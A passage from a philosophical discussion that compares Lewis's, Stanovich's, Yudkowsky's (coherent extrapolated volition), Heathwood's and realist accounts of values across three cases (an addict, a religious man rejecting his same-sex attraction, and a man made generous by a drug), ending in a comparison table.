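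On Heathwood's view, whether taking a drug benefits an addict depends partly on whether it appeals to him. Some addicts feel compelled to take a drug that no longer appeals to them, and satisfying that compulsion does them no good. If the drug does appeal to an addict and has no bad effects, taking it benefits him, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Real addictions have many bad effects, so the view rarely implies that an addict should be given his drug. A realist asks whether the drugged life is worth wanting and treats the addict's hatred of that life as evidence that it isn't.

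Daniel, who rejects his attraction to men because of his faith, is a harder case. Lewis's test requires him to vividly imagine both a life with a man he loves and a life of celibacy in his church. But Daniel may regard imagining life with a man as a temptation he ought to avoid, while a friend might think prayer is just as likely to distort the result. If Daniel chooses the procedure, he may include prayer and leave out the imagining, and anyone who insists on the imagining overrules one of his process desires. The choice of procedure may therefore determine which of his desires count as considered values before he begins to reflect.

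On Heathwood's view, Daniel's attraction and his love of his church both count towards his welfare, each according to how strongly it draws him. A rule he follows only from a cold sense of duty would not count. A realist thinks Daniel is right to reject his attraction only if the teaching is true.

George's generosity easily passes most of these tests. He is glad that he cares about strangers, so he wants the desire he has. A drug caused his generosity, but that makes no difference on Lewis's or Heathwood's account, and a realist can say that the drug led him to see something true.

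Coherent extrapolated volition is less clear, because it could account for George's objection to the drug in two ways. One is to tell him about the drug, as Betty would be told why she supports her cause, and see whether he still wants to be generous, which he does. The other is to undo every influence he rejects and extrapolate from the man he was before. That man might have become generous some other way, perhaps by working in a refugee camp, or stayed as he was. Both methods respect a process desire, but only the first is sure to keep the generosity that George now endorses.

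| Account | The addict's craving | Daniel's rejection of his attraction | George's generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Not a value if people like him would still want to lose it after vivid imagining | Depends on what he would want to want after imagining both lives | Counts if he would still want to have it after vivid imagining |
| Stanovich | In conflict with his second-order preference, and probably the side to change | In conflict with his attraction, and either side might change | Counts, because the levels agree |
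| Yudkowsky | Left out, if he wishes to be free of it | Depends on how he wants his wishes extrapolated | Counts if he only has to learn about the drug, but uncertain if the extrapolation undoes it |
| Heathwood (on welfare) | Satisfying it benefits him only if the drug appeals to him | Counts as far as he feels drawn to the life he chooses, but so does the attraction | Helping people benefits him if it appeals to him |
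| Realism | Counts only if the drug is worth wanting | Right only if the teaching is true | Worth having, however he got it |
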